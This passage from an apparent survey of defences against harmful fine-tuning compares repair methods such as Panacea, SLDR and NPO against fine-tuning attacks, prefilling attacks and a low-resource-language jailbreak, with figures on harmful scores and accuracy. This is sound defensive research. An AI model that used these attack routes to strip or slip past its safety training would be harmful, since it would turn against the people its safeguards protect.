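Almost all of Panacea's reduction in harmful score comes from that final step. With 10% harmful data in GSM8K, the harmful score was 45.8 for SFT, 44.3 for Panacea without the final step and 20.1 with it. Accuracy with the step was 16.7%, slightly higher than SFT's. Doubling the length of ε lowered the harmful score to 8.3 and accuracy to 15.1%, and making it five times as long lowered them to 2.1 and 6.3%. The λ term matters much less, since cutting λ to a tenth of its default raised the harmful score only to 22.5. A provider might therefore get most of the benefit by computing ε once, after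 ordinary fine-tuning.

As published, Panacea computes its perturbation throughout fine-tuning, which lengthened the run from 0.17 to 0.42 hours. So although its developers class it as a post-fine-tuning defence, the provider has to decide to use it before training starts. *Q-realign* (2026) criticises repair methods for depending on information from the fine-tuning run or needing extra training. Its own method restores safety during quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run.

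Wang and colleagues varied the share of harmful data, which shows whether the repair still works as the damage grows. They didn't vary the learning rate or the number of epochs.

| Harmful data | SFT | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 27.2 | 20.1 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 35.3 | 34.8 |

Both repairs removed much of the damage, but more remained when a larger share of the data was harmful. With 50% harmful data, Panacea's harmful score was 65.5. A higher learning rate that did more damage would probably also leave more damage after the repair.

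Panacea also helped when the attacker's harmful examples came from a different dataset than the provider's. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score on AdvBench prompts was 41.7 for Panacea and 84.8 for SFT.

### Curvature-aware restoration

A repair is easier if fine-tuning leaves the structure of a model's safety training in place. Bach and colleagues offer evidence that it does, besides the loss correlations described earlier. They moved the weights of Llama-3-8B over a 20-by-20 grid and measured the loss at each point, before and after fine-tuning. By their measure, the shape of the resulting loss landscape changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. In a LoRA run, the changes were 12.79% and 71.98%.

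Like the correlations, this measure is unaffected by a uniform drop in the harmful loss, and the grid covers only two directions close to the model's current weights. Still, the result suggests that directions which raised the harmful loss before fine-tuning also raise it afterwards, as a repair requires.

Their method looks for weights that

maximise L_forget(θ), subject to L_retain(θ) ≤ L_retain(θ_tuned) + 0.1

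Here L_forget is the loss on harmful examples, L_retain is the loss on the user's task and θ_tuned is the fine-tuned model. The basic step is

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_forget

where H describes how sharply the task loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step where the task loss is steeply curved and allows a larger one where it is flat.

Suppose a model has two weights, the harmful loss has a gradient of (1, 1), and the task loss has a curvature of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. If the task loss is at its minimum, a plain step of (1, 1) raises the harmful loss by about 2 and the task loss by ½(100 + 1) = 50.5. The curvature-aware step, (0.01, 1), raises the harmful loss by about 1.01 and the task loss by only about 0.5.

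Computing H exactly for a large model is impossible in practice. Bach and colleagues estimate it for the LoRA weights from changes in the gradient over a few trial steps, and repeat the whole repair three times with 50 harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair cut the share of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the 1.4% before fine-tuning. GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5%.

The comparison with simpler methods also raises a question about Panacea, because raising the harmful loss did not reliably produce refusals. Plain gradient ascent raised it from 8.8 to 25.9, but 24.5% of the answers were still harmful, and accuracy on a test of science questions fell from 51.8% to 30.5%. The curvature-aware method raised the loss only to 15.5. A high harmful loss means the model is unlikely to give one particular harmful answer, but it may still give a different one or write nonsense.

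The repair worked less well after full-parameter fine-tuning. It cut harmful answers from 42.0% to 10.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% on Llama-2-7B. Even after the repair, the LoRA-tuned Llama-3.1 was more vulnerable to attacks that start its answer with a few compliant words. These attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.4% before fine-tuning.

These experiments don't test the settings at which the earlier defences fail worst. The main runs used only harmless data, for one epoch in batches of 128. That is about 117 steps at a learning rate of 2e-4, so no trained weight could move more than about 0.023.

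### Mild and severe damage

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same repairs to models with different amounts of damage. They fine-tuned Llama models for one epoch on harmless data from several fields and measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts. One repair, task arithmetic, adds a fixed change, taken from a separate model with extra safety training, to the damaged model's weights. Another, negative preference optimisation (NPO), trains the damaged model further to make harmful answers less likely.

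| Model and training data | Refusal rate before repair | After task arithmetic | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 51.9% | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 99.1% |

The fixed change was enough to repair mild damage but not severe damage. NPO did well even on the worst-damaged model, perhaps because further training can continue until the model refuses. A model that refuses too much also has a high refusal rate, so these figures alone don't show that NPO left the model useful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that further safety training can partly reverse the damage, though it often makes the model slightly less useful.

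Tests on newer models fit this pattern, though repair can reduce accuracy substantially even when the damage is mild. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2 with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 20.9 for SFT, 7.8 for Panacea and 1.5 for Antidote. But Antidote lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 84.9%, and by almost as much when the user's data was clean. On Mistral-7B with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 49.4 for SFT, 37.9 for Panacea and 7.1 for Antidote.

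*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a single safe example restored models to their earlier level of safety, even after training on 1,000 harmful examples had pushed attack success close to 100%. The method did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it. It lowered the harmful score from 11.4 to 3.9 on BeaverTails prompts but raised it from 15.8 to 22.5 on another set, DirectHarm4.

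SLDR avoids most of the trade-off between safety and accuracy by keeping both the fine-tuned model and a repaired version. After fine-tuning, the provider trains a small LoRA adapter on 100 harmful questions with safe answers. For each new question, the system compares the model's activations with those for known harmful and harmless questions, and switches the adapter on only if they are closer to the harmful ones. The harmful score stayed at or below 0.4 even when all the fine-tuning data was harmful, and accuracy hardly changed. With the adapter always on, accuracy on AGNEWS, the news classification task, was 72.7% instead of 84.3%.

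SLDR's repair changes only the two layers with the strongest opposite effects on refusal, but training the adapter on other layers worked almost as well. The safe examples and the switch therefore seem to matter more than the choice of layers. SLDR is also weak against disguised questions. Its harmful score was 61.5 under an attack based on Zulu, a language with relatively little training data, compared with 66.8 for SFT.

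### Why repair doesn't protect released weights

Someone has to apply all of these repairs after training and before the model is used. A hosted service can do this because users see only the model's answers. It can test a fine-tuned model, prune it or train it further, test it again, and refuse to deploy it if it is still unsafe. SLDR also requires the provider to control the model while it answers questions, because an attacker who ran the model could leave the adapter off.

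Attackers with downloaded weights will skip the repair, and releasing an already repaired model doesn't help, because they can fine-tune it again. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal similarly call external guardrails irrelevant once an adversary has complete control. Repair is still useful to a company that fine-tunes an open model in good faith and finds that it has become less safe. As Seth and colleagues point out, the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to measure the damage and fix it.
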